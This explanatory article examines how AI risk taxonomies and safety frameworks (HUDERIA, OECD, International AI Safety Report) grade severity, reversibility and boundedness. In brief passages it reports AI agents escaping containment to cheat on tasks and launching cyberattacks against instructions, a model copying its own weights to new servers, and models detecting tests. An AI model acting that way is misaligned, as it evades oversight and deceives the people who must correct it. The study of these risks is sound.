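# How AI Risk Taxonomies and Frontier Safety Frameworks Grade Severity and Reversibility

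## What severity, breadth, reversibility and boundedness mean

Governments, researchers and AI developers publish documents that sort the harms artificial intelligence (AI) could cause. Some are risk taxonomies, which divide risks into categories, usually to describe them and cover their range. Others are frontier safety frameworks, in which a developer of advanced AI states which dangerous capabilities it watches for and what it will do when a model has them. The usual definition of risk is the combination of the probability of a harm and the severity of that harm. This definition appears on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, which reproduces the definitions in the EU's AI Act, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same words. Severity is how bad a harm is if it happens, regardless of how likely it is.

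A society can learn by trial and error only from harms it can recover from, so a risk scheme's severity grades are more useful if they identify those harms.

### Learning from error

Much of safety practice consists of learning from failures after they happen. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that the aviation industry learns collectively from failure and has an infrastructure for investigating it. AI has a more limited equivalent in public incident databases, which depend mainly on trade and news reporting. In *Searching for Safety*, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that learning from error how to recover is usually better than trying to prevent every harm in advance, though he accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm.

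In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined existential risks as those whose outcome would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He argued that we cannot manage these risks by seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from experience, because there would be no second attempt. Car accidents, Chernobyl, earthquakes and influenza epidemics have shaped human attitudes to risk because disasters of those types have happened many times.

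Machine learning theory has a formal version of the same limit. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the learner can't tell which is which without trying one. Trying the wrong one is the catastrophe, so no learning method can guarantee a good result without another source of information. Nearly all of learning theory avoids this difficulty by assuming that the learner can recover from any error. Plaut and colleagues drop that assumption and let the learner ask a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations. They prove that, under standard assumptions, the learner's average shortfall against the mentor and its rate of asking both shrink towards zero. The proof requires a mentor who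 already knows how to act, and it is hard to say who that would be for a disaster that has never happened.

People disagree about how far to carry this reasoning. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, borrow the idea of "ruin" from probability and insurance, where it means a loss from which there is no recovery, like a gambler losing his whole fortune. Small chances of ruin add up. Someone who runs an independent one-in-ten-thousand risk ten thousand times has about a 63% chance of being ruined, and that chance approaches certainty as the exposures continue. Taleb and colleagues conclude that society should refuse any action that carries a genuine risk of global ruin, whatever its benefits. Critics usually reply that someone can allege a tiny chance of irreversible disaster against almost any new technology,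 and that forbidding all such trials also prevents people from learning from them. Both sides need to know which harms are actually irreversible. A scheme that puts too many harms in that class would stop useful trials, while a scheme without the class would not distinguish trials that risk ruin from those that don't.

### Four properties of a harm

Scale is the size of a harm, measured in deaths, injuries, money or depth of damage. Breadth is how many people, places or systems the harm reaches. Human rights assessors call this scope, and they grade severity by scale, scope and irremediability. Reversibility is how fully, how quickly and at what cost people can restore the situation before the harm. A harm is irremediable when no feasible measure can repair it or compensate for it. A harm is bounded when its mechanism limits the loss from one incident, and unbounded when there is no limit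 short of a whole population or system.

Most of these concepts are older than the debate about AI. In *Prometheus Unbound*, Klinke and Renn (1999) proposed eight criteria for evaluating risks, among them the extent of damage, its geographic dispersion (ubiquity), its duration (persistency) and its reversibility. Persistency differs from reversibility because damage can last for decades and still be repairable, as when people replant a forest. Boundedness is not among the eight, and the closest idea in their work is a distinction between hazards whose maximum damage analysts can estimate and hazards whose maximum they cannot.

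Four simple cases show that the properties come apart.

| Harm | Scale | Breadth | Reversibility | Cap on one incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single death | One life | One person | None | One life |
| A worldwide software outage, fixed in days | Large losses of work and money | Very wide | High, within days | The machines that run the software |
| A bank fraud | Up to the balances attacked | The account holders | High, if someone repays them | The money in the accounts |
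| A self-spreading pathogen | From one case to millions | Grows with each round of infection | None for the dead | None short of everyone susceptible |

The outage ranks far worse than the single death by breadth, but the death ranks worse by reversibility. A scheme that records only one of the two will therefore misplace one of these harms, and a scheme that blends them into one grade will hide the reason for the grade. A broad and mostly reversible event can also contain irreversible losses. If a hospital patient dies because the outage took down the ward's computers, restoring the software does not reverse that death. Reimbursing the victims of a fraud restores their balances by moving the loss to the bank. The cap on the fraud holds for one incident only. A criminal who repeats the method at a thousand banks can empty the accounts at all of them, so easy repetition is a concern even where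 each attack is bounded.

Reversibility also depends on who has to recover. Plaut and colleagues count a self-driving car crash as a catastrophe because the car cannot compensate for it by driving superbly later. That is true for the people in the car, but the society around them survives, investigates and changes its rules. Bostrom accounts for this difference by sorting risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by whether they are "endurable" or "terminal" for those affected. A fatal car crash is personal and terminal, while thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. A limited nuclear war might be terminal for the cities it destroys but endurable for humanity as a whole. Whether trial and error can work depends on whether those who are supposed to learn can recover, so calling a harm "irreversible" is incomplete without specifying which person, city or species cannot recover.

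### Why "very large" and "unbounded" differ

A hazard can be very large in scale and still be bounded. Klinke and Renn list dams among the hazards with very high potential damage and very low probability. A dam failure can kill a great many people, but it can release only the water behind the dam, so an engineer could calculate the limit of the flood before the dam is built.

A contagious disease works differently, because each case can produce others. If each infected person infects R others on average, the expected total from one case is 1 + R + R² + R³ and so on. When R is below 1, the sum is 1/(1 − R), so an R of 0.9 gives an average outbreak of ten cases. When R is above 1, the sum has no limit, and the outbreak grows until susceptible people become scarce or somebody intervenes. With an R of 2, the thirty-third round of infection alone would have more cases than the world has people.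 A harm is "unbounded" in this sense if nothing in the way it works stops it before it has spread through the population, even though the number of people harmed is finite.

The same arithmetic shows why boundedness is a property of the mechanism, not of the loss observed so far. After ten rounds, an outbreak with R at 0.9 has produced about 7 cases on average, and one with R at 1.1 about 19. Both totals are small, and chance alone could reverse their order, so someone grading the outbreaks by case count would rate them about the same, although only the first is dying out. Similarly, a severity floor (the smallest loss that counts under a definition, such as 50 deaths) or a severity band with no upper limit can show that a loss is large, but not whether anything would stop it growing.

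Taleb and colleagues illustrate the point by contrasting weight with wealth. No one weighs more than ten average adults, so no single person can dominate the total weight of a crowd, but one person can own more than the poorest two billion people combined. A long record of past losses is a fair guide to the worst case when harms resemble weight, but when they resemble wealth, the next event can exceed everything in the record. Their example is the financial crash of 2008. Data from the 1980s onward showed a stability that economists named "the great moderation", while financial firms were becoming more dependent on one another and so more able to bring each other down. Anyone who examined these connections could have seen the danger, but it did not show in the record of past losses. This argument is persuasive, and it does not depend on their more contestable step of treating ruin as an infinite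 loss. However, their grouping of spreading harm with irreversible harm needs amending. The two often occur together, but a computer worm that spreads everywhere and leaves every file recoverable would be unbounded and reversible.

Three confusions are easy to fall into here.

- A limit that people impose differs from a limit in the mechanism. Quarantine, contact tracing and vaccines can push R below 1, and an epidemic that stopped because health workers did all this was not bounded to begin with. The distinction matters for planning, since the limit disappears if the response fails.
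- An unknown maximum differs from no maximum. Klinke and Renn put sudden, self-reinforcing climate change among the risks whose extent nobody can yet ascertain, which is a statement about knowledge. Conversely, they place AIDS among the risks whose maximum damage is largely known. For a contagious disease that maximum may simply be everyone susceptible, and knowing the figure does not supply a cap.
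- Legal writers use "unbounded" in another sense. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, applies it to harms that cross national borders and so escape any one country's courts. One of Tran's examples is an Australian mayor who considered suing over false bribery claims produced by ChatGPT, a chatbot made by the American company OpenAI. That harm crossed a border, but it fell on one man's reputation.

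### The documents and their purposes

Four kinds of document grade AI harms, each for a different purpose. Scientific assessments gather evidence for decision-makers. The main example is the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Independent experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio write it, with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, and it makes no specific policy recommendations. Databases, such as the MIT AI Risk Repository, help researchers and analysts find risks, compare them and notice gaps. Academic researchers compile the Repository from existing publications.

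A law creates duties that authorities can enforce, so its categories have to be ones a regulator or court can apply. The EU's AI Act (*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*) is such a law. It is accompanied by a non-binding Code of Practice that AI developers can sign. Frontier safety frameworks are company policies that tell a developer's own staff and the public when a model needs stronger safeguards. They typically consist of if-then commitments, in which the company takes a stated measure if a model reaches a stated threshold. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025.

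A database doesn't need an enforceable threshold, and a statute can reasonably leave out a harm that no court could assess. A document's purpose also affects how much it needs to say about recovery. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) distinguishes three aims: making shocks rare, learning as much as possible from those that occur, and learning even when none occurs. It criticizes current policies for addressing only the first. Prevention may be the natural focus for a company deciding whether to release a model, but a government that also has to plan for failure needs to know which failures it could learn from.

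### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

The *International AI Safety Report* and the EU AI Act use "systemic risk" in nearly opposite senses. In the Report, systemic risks arise from the way AI changes behaviour, organisations and social structures, "rather than directly from AI capabilities". One example is job losses across an economy as firms adopt AI. In the Act, systemic risk is a legal category of model risk. Under the definition that the European Commission reproduces, the risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to such things as public health, security or fundamental rights. It must also be able to spread at scale through the chain of products and services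 built on the models.

The Report notes the difference, but people repeat the phrase "systemic risk" without that caveat. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon may pose a systemic risk under the Act, while the Report classifies the same danger as malicious use. Taleb and colleagues use "systemic" in a third sense, for harm that spreads through a connected system instead of staying local, and only this sense is close to "unbounded".

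## Scale, scope and irremediability in human rights assessment

Specialists in business and human rights made irreversibility a separate part of severity more than a decade before AI developers began publishing safety frameworks. Their test comes from the UN's *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, a set of 31 non-binding principles for states and companies that the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under the official commentary to Principle 14, a company judges the severity of a human rights impact by its "scale, scope and irremediable character".

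The UN human rights office's 2012 interpretive guide defines scale as the gravity of an impact, and scope as the number of people it affects now or will affect later, for instance through the delayed effects of pollution. Irremediability is any limit on restoring those people to a situation at least equivalent to their situation before the impact. Money counts only to the extent that it achieves that restoration, so a payment to a bereaved family does not make a death remediable. An impact can be severe on any one of these three grounds.

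"Scale" here excludes the number of people affected, which falls under scope. Companies that cannot address every impact at once should start with the most severe ones and those that would become irremediable if action were delayed.

Some AI developers have since used the word "irremediable" in their frameworks, but the fullest adaptations of the test to AI come from two intergovernmental bodies, the Council of Europe and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

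### How HUDERIA works

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) gives public bodies and companies a non-binding procedure for assessing what an AI system could do to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It has four elements:

1. **Context-based risk analysis.** The project team describes the system, the people it may affect and the conditions that make harm likelier, such as a history of discrimination in the sector. The team then lists the possible impacts and gives each an initial rating.
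2. **Stakeholder engagement.** The team consults people whom the system may affect, especially those with little influence over its design.
3. **Risk and impact assessment.** The team works out how each harm could come about and rates it again, using what it has learned.
4. **Mitigation plan.** The team decides how to prevent or repair each harm and who is responsible.

The team repeats the review as the system or its surroundings change. The team bases each rating on four variables, which it considers separately for every area of concern and every affected group. The last column of the table shows how they were scored in an early draft, described below.

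| Variable | What the team estimates | Levels in the adopted text | Levels in the 2022 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | How serious the consequences are | None | Four, scored 1 to 4 |
| Scope | How many people the harm affects, how vulnerable they are and for how long it lasts | None | Four bands by headcount, scored 0.5 to 2 |
| Reversibility | How far people can return to their earlier situation or an equivalent one, and with what effort | None | No score at this stage |
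| Probability | How likely the harm is | None | Four, scored 1 to 4 |

The adopted text contains no formula for combining the four factors. The Council of Europe suggests that users consider setting up their own method, which could be a calculation, a matrix, a set of rules or a qualitative judgement. The team then uses the initial rating for triage. It can stop if harm is unlikely or insignificant. If the system is incompatible with human rights, nobody should build or deploy it, so the remaining elements of the assessment are also unnecessary. Serious impacts justify going on to those elements.

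This is looser than the original plan. In the Council of Europe's *Outline of HUDERIA Risk and Impact Assessment Methodology* (2022), the secretariat said it was working on "clear, concrete and objective criteria" for identifying AI systems that pose significant risks. Flexibility makes sense because the same procedure has to serve a village charity and a national tax office, but two teams can now follow it faithfully from the same facts and arrive at different ratings.

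### The scoring formula that HUDERIA left out

The draft with numbers came from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, which a Council of Europe committee had asked for a proposal. In *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework for AI systems* (2022), the Institute proposed a preliminary "risk index number" for each harm:

risk index = gravity + number of people affected + likelihood

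A total of 5 or less is low risk, 5.5 to 6 is moderate, 6.5 to 7.5 is high, and 8 or more is very high. The Institute added the scores instead of multiplying them because each step on its scales stands for a roughly proportional increase, as on a logarithmic scale.

The sum excludes remediability, which the Institute deferred to a later phase in which the people affected would take part. The gravity score still partly reflects it, because its definitions take into account how long the damage lasts. "Serious" harm (2 points) involves a temporary degradation of a person's dignity, autonomy or integrity, and "critical" harm (3 points) involves an enduring one. "Catastrophic" harm (4 points) includes loss of life and irreversible injury.

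### A worked example: 10,000 wrongly refused benefits

Suppose an AI system at a welfare agency wrongly stops payments to 10,000 people, and an assessor rates the harm as "likely" in both of two versions of the case. In the first, the agency finds the error within a month and pays the arrears along with any late fees. In the second, the agency takes a year to find it, and by then landlords have evicted some claimants and others have lasting health damage because they could not afford medicine.

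| Entry | Found within a month | Found after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Temporary hardship | Lost homes and lasting damage to health |
| Scope | 10,000 people, for weeks | 10,000 people, some of them for years |
| Reversibility | High, because repayment restores their position | Low for those who lost homes or health |
| Probability | Likely | Likely |
| Score under the 2022 draft | 2 + 0.5 + 3 = 5.5 (moderate) | 3 + 0.5 + 3 = 6.5 (high) |

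If anyone dies or suffers irreversible injury, gravity rises to 4 and the total to 7.5, which is still "high". The software error is the same in both versions, and the agency can pay the same arrears, but after a year the money no longer restores people to their previous situation. The delay made the harm irremediable, which is why both the UN principles and HUDERIA give priority to harms that are getting harder to repair.

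Three details of the 2022 draft make these scores less firm than they look. The text classes the combination in the middle column (serious, likely, up to 10,000 people) as high risk, but the formula and the table of levels make it moderate. Under the draft, assessors also enter the worst case for gravity. Since nobody can know before launch how quickly the agency will notice, a cautious assessor would enter 4 for both versions, which would remove the difference between them. Finally, the headcount includes everyone the whole system would affect at full size, whether or not it harms them. If the agency's system handles two million claimants, the scope score is 2 instead of 0.5, and each total rises by 1.5.

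The adopted HUDERIA text gives no number, but it handles the example better in one respect because the team rates each affected group separately. The team can therefore record that claimants with savings will recover once the arrears arrive and that claimants without savings may not. A single score for all 10,000 people would hide this difference. The Council of Europe notes that vulnerable groups often need more effort to overcome the same harm.

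Reversibility also affects what the team should do. HUDERIA ranks the possible responses from most to least preferred: avoid the harm, mitigate it, restore the people affected to their earlier situation, and compensate them. A quick appeals process with back payment is a reasonable safeguard when the payment would undo the loss. Otherwise, only compensation would remain after the event, so the agency would have good reason to act earlier, for example by having a caseworker review every cancellation before it takes effect.

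### The OECD's incident form and company guidance

The OECD addresses severity in two places but retains irremediability in only one of them. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines four levels of event. A hazard could plausibly cause harm, and an incident does cause it. A serious incident involves, for example, a death, serious harm to health or a serious violation of human rights. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may "test or exceed its capacity to cope, using its own resources".

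These definitions require irreversibility only for disruptions of critical infrastructure, which must be both serious and irreversible to count as serious incidents. This wording follows the EU's AI Act. Read literally, it would not cover a week-long power cut as a disruption if engineers then repaired it, although a death during the power cut would count as a serious incident. Perset and Aranda also listed reversibility, with the values "reversible" and "irreversible", among eleven dimensions of harm drawn from more than 30 existing frameworks. They expected the OECD's future reporting framework to address it.

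*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out a form with 29 fields, seven of them mandatory, but none records whether the harm can be undone. Severity is mandatory and runs from hazard to disaster. An optional field quantifies the harm by deaths, injuries, economic losses, number of people affected and compensation. Another records the action taken, with "remediation" as one of the options. The gap may exist because the OECD drew the fields from four sources, including a portal for product recalls and two AI incident trackers, and not from the wider set of frameworks behind the earlier list.

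On this form, both versions of the benefits case would show 10,000 people affected and, if the agency paid, some compensation. The person filing the report could mention the evictions in the free-text description, but an analyst could not filter thousands of reports for losses that compensation did not repair. This is a weakness in a form meant to help governments learn from incidents, and one more field would fix it.

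The OECD's advice to companies is much closer to the UN test. In its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, the OECD (2026) tells companies to rank harms by likelihood and severity, and to judge severity by scale, scope and irremediable character. The guidance sets no levels or formula and describes severity as context-specific. A company facing one unlikely but very severe risk and one likely but milder risk has to show that it is monitoring both and can respond to whichever it considers more significant at the time.

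The OECD guidance illustrates wide scope with a case much like the one above, in which a biased system leads a government to cancel financial aid for thousands of families. Its example of irremediable character is a chatbot that recommends self-harm to one user.

### One death and a pandemic

Human rights assessors judge irremediability by whether the people harmed can be restored to their previous situation, not by whether society can recover. Death can't be reversed, so a single death gets the maximum score for irremediability, the same as a pandemic that kills millions.

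Defenders of the method can reply that the scope variable already records the difference between one death and a pandemic. HUDERIA supports this reading. The Council of Europe advises that any way of combining the variables may account for both grave harms to a few people and slighter harms to many, and for democracy and the rule of law it points to wide and long-lasting effects. There is also a principled reason to judge irremediability from the position of the person harmed. Human rights belong to individuals, and a test based only on whether society recovers could discount any single death because society survives it.

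This reply is sound as long as the scope measure separates large numbers of people from enormous ones. The measure in the 2022 draft does not, because its top band starts just above one million people. That band would include both a health insurer with 1.2 million policyholders, which the Council of Europe gives as an example of a merely "large" system, and a harm that reaches everyone on Earth. The bottom band is also crude, since it groups one person with 10,000.

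This scoring can rank a single likely death above an unlikely pandemic. A small medical system that is "likely" to kill one patient scores 4 + 0.5 + 3 = 7.5. A system that is "unlikely" to help cause a pandemic that infects most of the world and kills ten million people scores 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. Both scores count as "high". If "unlikely" meant one chance in a thousand, the expected deaths from the pandemic would still be 10,000, against at most one from the medical system.

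Most of this comes from where the bands stop. Each tenfold increase in the number of people affected above 10,000 adds half a point, up to the last band. If the pattern continued beyond that band, a harm reaching billions of people would score 3.5 for scope, and the pandemic's total would be 8.5, or "very high".

The Institute designed the index to decide how much further scrutiny a project needs, and both systems would get a lot of it. It also rejected reducing human rights risks to a cost-benefit calculation, so it might not accept expected deaths as the standard. The ceiling matters less for the recruitment tools and welfare systems the Institute had in mind, which are unlikely to start a pandemic, than for general-purpose models assessed with the same method, which could help people make biological weapons.

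The adopted HUDERIA text has no such ceiling. Its examples of system size range from a charity with 60 employees to an identity platform that affects over 50 million people, and nothing prevents a team from entering "everyone". The defenders' reply is therefore stronger for the current version than for the draft. However, a team that builds its own scoring bands could easily reintroduce the ceiling.

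Even a headcount with no upper limit does not show whether a harm is bounded. A team could enter 10,000 people for the benefits error and the same number for an outbreak it expects health workers to contain. Under scope, HUDERIA prompts teams to consider whether cumulative or aggregate effects could widen the impact beyond the first estimate, which is the closest it comes to recording the difference. A careful team could explain in its answer that a harm spreads by itself, but none of the four variables requires it to.

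## How the International AI Safety Report sorts risks

The *International AI Safety Report* covers a whole class of technology and sorts risks by how the harm arises, so harms of very different sizes can share a category. It gives the risks no severity scores, levels or ranks. A HUDERIA team, by contrast, rates one AI system at a time, separately for each group that system may affect.

The Report's second edition came out in February 2026, following the first in January 2025. According to Bengio and colleagues, governments wanted the Report because a clear understanding of the risks would let institutions act "in proportion to their severity and likelihood". More than 30 people wrote the second edition, and over 100 experts contributed in all. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of the advisory panel, but Bengio and colleagues kept full discretion over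 the content. Reviewers from companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI also commented.

The International AI Safety Report covers general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform many kinds of task. It concentrates on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of this AI's capabilities. The Report draws on evidence published before December 2025, so its statements about what AI cannot yet do have quickly become outdated.

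### Three categories and eight risks

| Category | How the harm arises | Risks covered |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Someone deliberately uses AI to cause harm | AI-generated content and criminal activity; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons |
| Malfunctions | An AI system fails or behaves in unexpected and harmful ways | Reliability failures; loss of control |
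| Systemic risks (in a different sense from the EU AI Act's) | Widespread use of AI changes society or the economy | Labour market impacts; risks to human autonomy |

Bengio and colleagues describe the categories as a way to analyse "different mechanisms of harm". They add that the list is not exhaustive, that a risk can fall into more than one category, and that including a risk does not imply that it is likely or severe.

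The rule sorts risks only by mechanism, so it can put the same outcome in two categories. For example, humanity could end up with equally little say over its own affairs in two ways. If an AI system evades oversight and nobody can regain control of it, that is a malfunction. People could also lose control gradually by leaving more and more important decisions to AI. Bengio and colleagues call this "passive" loss of control and discuss similar scenarios under human autonomy, which is a systemic risk.

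Cyberattacks raise the same problem. The Report lists them under malicious use, and it identified no case in which general-purpose AI had carried out a real attack from start to finish. *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, given in September 2026, described AI agents that had escaped containment to cheat on assigned tasks and had autonomously launched coordinated cyberattacks, against instructions. Under the Report's rule, those attacks would be malfunctions, although the victim may lose just as much whether or not a person ordered the attack.

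Bengio and colleagues use the usual definition of risk, but their glossary has no separate entry for "severity" or "catastrophic". Elsewhere they describe tools for grading risk, such as matrices of likelihood against impact, but do not apply any of them to the eight risks. This fits their account of risk management, in which taxonomies help identify risks and grading happens in a separate stage of analysis and evaluation.

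### Size

Most of the numbers in the Report measure what AI can do or how many people it reaches, not how much harm it causes. The section on biological and chemical weapons, for example, contains no estimate of how many people an attack could kill. It does report that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. It also cites a study of AI tools for biology in which 23% of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. About one in seven of the highest-performing tools therefore had high misuse potential and was free for anyone to modify. These figures help readers judge how easily someone could attempt an attack, but not how bad the attack would be.

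The evidence on cyberattacks has a similar gap. In one competition, an AI system found 77% of the vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted in real software. Ransomware attacks on industrial organisations rose by 87% in a year, according to one industry report, but Bengio and colleagues think AI probably played a secondary role in such attacks. They are unsure whether AI has increased the overall scale and severity of cyberattacks, because better detection could explain some of the growth.

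Around 60% of jobs in advanced economies are "exposed" to general-purpose AI, meaning that AI could perform or assist with some of their tasks, though workers may keep these jobs. Measured losses are much smaller. On one online platform, writing jobs had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% four months after ChatGPT's release. National studies in the United States and Denmark found no effect on overall employment, although other research found declines among early-career workers in the most exposed occupations.

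The section on human autonomy reports that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, roughly 490,000 people, show signs consistent with an acute mental health crisis, such as psychosis or mania. However, Bengio and colleagues find no clear evidence that chatbot use causes any particular mental health condition. The figure is a measure of breadth because it shows how many vulnerable people one product reaches each week.

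Loss of control is the exception, because Bengio and colleagues say directly that it could lead to outcomes as severe as "the marginalisation or extinction of humanity". They describe its likelihood as uncertain.

### Spread

The International AI Safety Report covers biological and chemical weapons in one section. Its description of the risk does not distinguish the unbounded harm of a contagious pathogen, which can spread beyond its first victims, from the bounded harm of a nerve agent. Only the countermeasures reflect this difference, since they include reducing the transmission of pathogens indoors and, in a later chapter, contact tracing and quarantine.

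The section on cyberattacks treats spread mainly as a matter of repetition. Full automation would remove the need for a human operator, so attackers could launch many more attacks. The section also describes experimental malware that contacts an AI service while it runs to request new code for evading antivirus software. The AI company can disrupt this malware by suspending the attacker's account. Attackers could avoid this by putting the model inside the malware, but models were then too large for that to be practical. This limit on the harm therefore depended on model size, and developers have good commercial reasons to make capable models smaller.

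For loss of control, the relevant ability is self-replication. In one laboratory study, researchers gave a model code and weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which determine its outputs) that they presented as its own, and the model copied them to new servers. On the evidence available in 2025, models could not reliably complete other necessary steps, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent computing power. Bengio and colleagues also name three features of a system's surroundings that affect how severe a loss of control could become: how critical the connected systems are, what the AI can reach and what it has permission to do. This is the closest they come to a method for estimating severity, and an organisation could apply it before deploying a system.

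Systemic risks grow with adoption. By mid-2025, 46% of American workers were using general-purpose AI, up from 30% the previous December. Damage to individual autonomy might also accumulate across economic, political and social systems until it crossed a threshold and affected society more broadly, though Bengio and colleagues call this highly speculative.

When many hospitals, banks and schools build on the same AI model, a single fault can affect all of them at once. Even models that different companies developed separately may share vulnerabilities. This is one of the clearest ways for harm to spread, but the Report covers it among the institutional challenges of managing AI, not in its chapter on the eight risks.

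### Recovery

Loss of control is the only one of the eight risks that Bengio and colleagues define by whether people can recover. In these scenarios, AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The glossary uses the slightly weaker phrase "no clear path to regaining control". Because the definition doesn't require recovery to be impossible, it covers both a disaster that a country could reverse with years of effort and one that nobody could reverse.

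Experts disagree about how likely loss of control is and how severe it could be. Some consider human extinction plausible. Others argue that AI will never develop the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different expectations about what future AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and where people will deploy it. In the 2026 edition, they judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control. The incidents that Bengio described in September are relevant because an agent that escapes containment and tries to avoid detection shows some of the behaviour that loss of control would involve. However, these incidents do not establish whether anyone could regain control of a more capable system.

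After earlier waves of automation, displaced workers suffered significant hardship, but many workers later saw strong gains in real wages. The labour market took a long time to recover, and the people who lost their jobs may not have been the ones who gained. Studies of retraining show mixed results. Some economists doubt that the historical pattern would hold if AI surpassed people at nearly all tasks, since there might not be enough new work for people to do.

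Bengio and colleagues say they cannot tell whether AI's effects on human autonomy are temporary or lasting. In one study, clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of using it. The Report does not say whether they would regain the skill with practice. Long-term studies of how people use chatbots are only starting to appear.

The International AI Safety Report discusses recovery after an attack in its chapter on resilience, not in its sections on cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. A table in that chapter sorts measures by whether they help society resist, absorb, recover from or adapt to a shock. The recovery measure for cyberattacks is to rebuild systems from offline backups without paying a ransom, and for biological attacks it is a stockpile of vaccines, antibiotics and equipment. Listing both under "recover" hides that a backup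 can restore a lost file exactly, whereas a stockpile can only limit further illness and death. The table has no row for loss of control.

There is little evidence that any of these measures works for AI, because the examples come from other kinds of disaster. In one example of stalled recovery, New York's airports reopened fairly quickly after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, but flights were still late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work.

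### Model releases that nobody can recall

The Report's plainest statement about irreversibility is that "open-weight model releases are irreversible" (Bengio et al.). Anyone can download the weights of such a model. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete their copies, which stops many casual misusers, but determined people can keep a copy or find one elsewhere. They can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. If the developer later finds a flaw and publishes a corrected version, users don't have to install it.

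Releasing a model's weights is irreversible whether or not the model causes harm. Bengio and colleagues accept that the benefits may outweigh the risks for models that are not capable enough to be dangerous. Open weights allow researchers and companies with little money to study and adapt AI, including for languages that large developers neglect. The provider of a closed model can withdraw or repair it after the first serious misuse, so trial and error remains possible. With an open-weight model, the first serious misuse may reveal the problem, but the developer can no longer withdraw or repair the copies that others already have. Theft of a closed model's weights would have the same effect, though nobody had publicly confirmed a case by December 2025.

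Some analysts propose judging each new model by its "marginal risk", the extra risk it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can compound. If ten successive releases each made a type of attack 10% more likely, the attack would end up about 2.6 times as likely as at the start. Because nobody can withdraw the earlier models, each release also raises the baseline for judging the next.

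The International AI Safety Report generally avoids telling people what to do, but it comes close to giving advice on open-weight models. It states that, to avoid catastrophic harm, their developers "should not release models without evaluating risks".

### Why missing data makes ranking hard

Ranking two risks requires at least a rough estimate of how likely and how severe each one is. But Bengio and colleagues conclude that systematic data on the prevalence and severity of AI harms "remains limited for most risks".

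- **Fraud and fake sexual images.** Researchers have many documented cases but no reliable totals. Most of the evidence comes from incident databases and journalism, and victims often stay silent out of embarrassment or fear of further harm. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said someone had made intimate images of them without consent, which is the kind of population-level figure that most other harms lack.
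- **Biological and chemical weapons.** Realistic studies could break national security laws or international treaties, and publishing the results could itself help an attacker. Researchers therefore test whether AI helps people with similar but harmless tasks, such as culturing low-risk bacteria.
- **Loss of control.** The severe scenarios have never happened, so estimates depend on laboratory experiments, theory and expert judgement.

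A government that ranked these risks by recorded harm would put fraud first, because fraud is recorded every day. Better reporting would improve the estimate for fraud but wouldn't make the ranking much fairer, because data on a pandemic or a permanent loss of control would arrive only with the disaster. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem the "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early may adopt useless or harmful measures, while those who wait may leave society exposed. The dilemma is much milder for bounded, recoverable harms, because waiting leads to some losses but also produces information. The Report, however, applies the dilemma to general-purpose AI as a whole.

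### What changed after the first edition

The 2025 edition also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Bengio and colleagues dropped these when they narrowed the scope to emerging risks, partly to complement a new UN scientific panel on AI. They selected risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, where uncertainty is greatest, so a familiar harm could be left out even if it was severe.

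The UN panel, which Bengio co-chairs, has since taken up many of those topics. The panel's preliminary report of July 2026 has seven domains, including the economy, human rights and democracy, and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). These are mostly areas of life, and the panel considers both opportunities and risks in them. The two documents therefore divide the subject differently, and neither divides it by severity.

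The second edition also added forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and four scenarios from the OECD. The scenarios range from stagnation to faster progress in AI capabilities by 2030, so they help governments anticipate what AI may be able to do more than how much damage it may cause. The updates on risks emphasise that models now more often detect when someone is testing them, and that several developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons. AI companions, which are chatbots designed for emotional engagement, also receive more attention, after some reached tens of millions of users.

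### The case for sorting by mechanism, and the cost

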